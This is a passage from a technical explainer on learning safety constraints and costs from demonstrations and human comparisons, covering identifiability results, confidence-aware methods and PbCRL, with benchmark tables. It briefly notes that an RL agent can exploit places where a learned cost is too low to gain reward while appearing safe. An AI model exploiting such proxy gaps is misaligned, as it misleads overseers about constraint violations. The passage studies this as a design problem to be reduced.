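*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, where the constraints are known and the algorithm must learn the reward. Its results help explain why so little can be learned from behaviour alone. In its simplest example, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions, which could be visiting charging station A or station B. The reward for A is 2 higher than for B, but A may receive at most 75% of visits. The expert also values some randomness, so without the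 limit it would choose A in e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, of cases. With the limit, it chooses A exactly 75% of the time.

An observer who doesn't know about the limit would conclude that A is worth only log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, more than B. If told about the limit, the observer could conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because any larger difference also leads to 75%. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that once the expert reaches a constraint's threshold, adding any positive multiple of that constraint's cost to the true reward leaves the expert's behaviour optimal.

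The inferred constraint also depends on the assumed reward. A designer who believes that A is worth 1.10 more will see no sign of a constraint in the 75%, while one who believes it is worth 2 more will infer a limit. Whether there is a limit matters when the rewards change. If A becomes worth 1 more than before, an expert with a limit still goes there 75% of the time, but an expert without one goes there 89% of the time.

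Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward works reliably in slightly different environments and under all other thresholds only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. A designer can sometimes achieve this by allowing only rewards built from a few chosen features, but choosing those features again requires someone who understands the task.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

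A few demonstrations may be consistent with many different constraints, but most methods return only one. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

It does so by treating the safety of a trajectory as the fraction of people who would call it safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and produces something like a count of votes for and against calling it safe. With 9 votes for and none against, the fraction has a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 1, so with 90% confidence it is at least 0.1^(1/10), or about 79%. With 99 votes for and none against, it is at least 0.1^(1/100), or about 98%. The constraint therefore starts strict and becomes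 looser as demonstrations accumulate.

The designer also sets a minimum return. If the best policy under the learned constraint earns less than this, the method requires more demonstrations. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop collecting data, but a low return may also mean that the true constraint rules out anything better, in which case more demonstrations wouldn't help. The stated confidence is also only as reliable as the network's votes.

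Guarantees can require a lot of data even when the designer knows the constraints. Suppose the designer wants to learn a reward from ten features with values between −1 and 1, at a discount factor of 0.99. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound requires about 19,200 demonstrations of about 440 steps each to ensure with 95% probability that the resulting policy scores within 0.1 per step of the expert. This bound covers the worst case. Far fewer demonstrations often suffice in practice, but then the designer has no guarantee.

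### Learning a cost from comparisons

It is often easier to judge two recordings than to produce a perfect one. In their 2026 paper on preferences, Li and colleagues learn a cost from people's answers about pairs of trajectories. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person is more likely to prefer the trajectory with the lower total cost:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))}}$$

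If the learned costs are 1 and 3, the model predicts that people will prefer the first trajectory 88% of the time. Training adjusts the cost function until the model's predictions match the answers as closely as possible. Each trajectory also has a label, safe or unsafe, which the model treats as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly on the threshold and has a learned cost of 0. The people who label the trajectories therefore decide where the threshold lies, so the designer doesn't have to state it.

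Comparisons show the order of the costs but not their size, and the average that a CMDP limits depends on their size. Suppose nine runs out of ten have a true cost of 0, the tenth has a cost of 300, and the threshold is 20. The average is 30, so the policy violates the constraint. A learned cost of −1 for each of the nine runs and 5 for the tenth puts them in the right order and matches every label. But its average is −0.4, which is below the learned cost's threshold of 0, so the algorithm treats the policy as safe.

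Li and colleagues argue that such rare, very high costs are typical, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit others soon. They therefore require the learned cost of an unsafe trajectory to exceed a positive number δ, which they call a dead zone, rather than just 0. They prove that this raises the learned costs of unsafe trajectories above those under the standard model. In the example, increasing the tenth run's cost from 5 to 10 would raise the average to 0.1 and reveal the violation.

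But if the tenth run had a true cost of 30, the true average would be only 3, and people would still give the same answers. The labels don't show which case applies, so δ is partly a guess about the true cost of the bad runs.

The table compares this method, PbCRL, with an agent that had access to the true cost and two other methods that learn from people's judgements. One uses the standard model without a dead zone. The other, RLSF, learns a yes-or-no cost from shorter pieces of trajectories. Each cell gives the return, then the true cost.

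| Task and threshold | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 2,619; 4.82 | 2,367; 4.66 | 2,494; 5.58 | 2,084; 3.26 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 3,057; 4.88 | 2,659; 4.62 | 2,807; 4.91 | 2,415; 3.66 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5,876; 5.03 | 5,247; 4.85 | 5,948; 5.89 | 4,816; 4.05 |
| Goal, 20 | 23.50; 20.70 | 23.41; 18.50 | 24.26; 26.97 | 5.78; 8.20 |
| Push, 35 | 4.77; 36.17 | 3.20; 34.86 | 4.09; 41.85 | 1.07; 20.05 |
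| Button, 40 | 8.96; 38.25 | 8.73; 37.51 | 9.01; 50.78 | −2.01; 4.26 |

PbCRL kept the average cost within the threshold on all six tasks. Its return was close to that of the agent with the true cost on Goal and Button, about 10% lower on the running tasks and 33% lower on Push. The standard model exceeded the threshold on five tasks, including Goal, where it was 35% over. On the sixth, Walker2d, it stayed within the threshold and had a higher return than PbCRL, so the dead zone isn't always an improvement. RLSF was too cautious on every task. In two simulated driving tasks, PbCRL stayed within the threshold but the standard model didn't.

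These results are encouraging, but they concern speed-limit violations and collisions, which a simulator can count. Li and colleagues motivate their method with requirements that nobody can write down, such as a comfortable ride, and for those no true cost is available to check the result. They also assume that people's answers contain no errors or contradictions, which would be false if passengers disagreed about what is comfortable.

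### Written instructions and language models

Most requirements start as written instructions, but these usually leave out details needed to define a cost. "Keep out of the water" leaves open whether one wet wheel counts, and whether one wet trip in 100 is acceptable. Someone still has to decide this, either in advance or by labelling examples. If a language model instead translates the instruction into a temporal-logic formula, the formula may be wrong in the ways already described.

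When the agent is itself a language model, the constraint is often something like "don't give harmful answers", which a simple counter can't measure. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method, uses the standard model to learn a cost from comparisons. Li and colleagues compared it with PbCRL in a small experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged how often each method's answers won for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The last column is the average cost according to a learned cost model, where lower is better.

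| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

The learned cost and the judge rank the four methods in the same order for harmlessness, which suggests that the cost measures something relevant. They agree less on the size of the differences. Safe RLHF and PbCRL differ by only 0.06 in learned cost but by 5.6 percentage points in harmless win rate, while PPO and Safe RLHF differ by 2.40 in cost and 15.8 points in win rate. A threshold on this cost would therefore be hard to translate into an acceptable rate of harmful answers. The judge is also a model, so the table doesn't show how often people would find the answers harmful.

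### What the designer gives up

A learned cost is most reliable for behaviour that resembles its training data, but reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour. If the learned cost is too low somewhere, an agent can earn more reward there without appearing to violate the constraint. Any proxy has this problem, but the designer can't look for gaps in a neural network by reading it. A hand-written cost is safe if it never understates the true cost, and Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues aim for this property. A cost that only fits the data may be too low in the very places the agent finds.

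Li and colleagues reduce the problem by asking people to label a small batch of new trajectories at intervals during training. On Goal, where the cost threshold was 20, the extra labels lowered the agent's true cost from 22.70 to 18.50. On Push, where the threshold was 35, they lowered it from 37.48 to 34.86. People therefore have to keep reviewing the agent's behaviour during training, instead of labelling data only once. Some of that behaviour is unsafe, so this again requires a simulator.

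PbCRL also still needs some tuning. It has a setting that rewards the cost function for giving different trajectories clearly different costs, and making this setting ten times larger reduced the return on Goal from 23.4 to 6.5. Of the four values of the dead zone δ tested on Goal and Push, 1 worked best, while 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues could see this because they knew the true costs, but a designer who is learning a cost because nobody can write it down has only the labels. PbCRL does use the labels to adjust δ during training, by comparing the share of trajectories that the cost function classifies as unsafe with the share that people label unsafe. This can correct a cost function that classifies too many or too few trajectories as unsafe, but it doesn't show how much worse one unsafe trajectory is than another.
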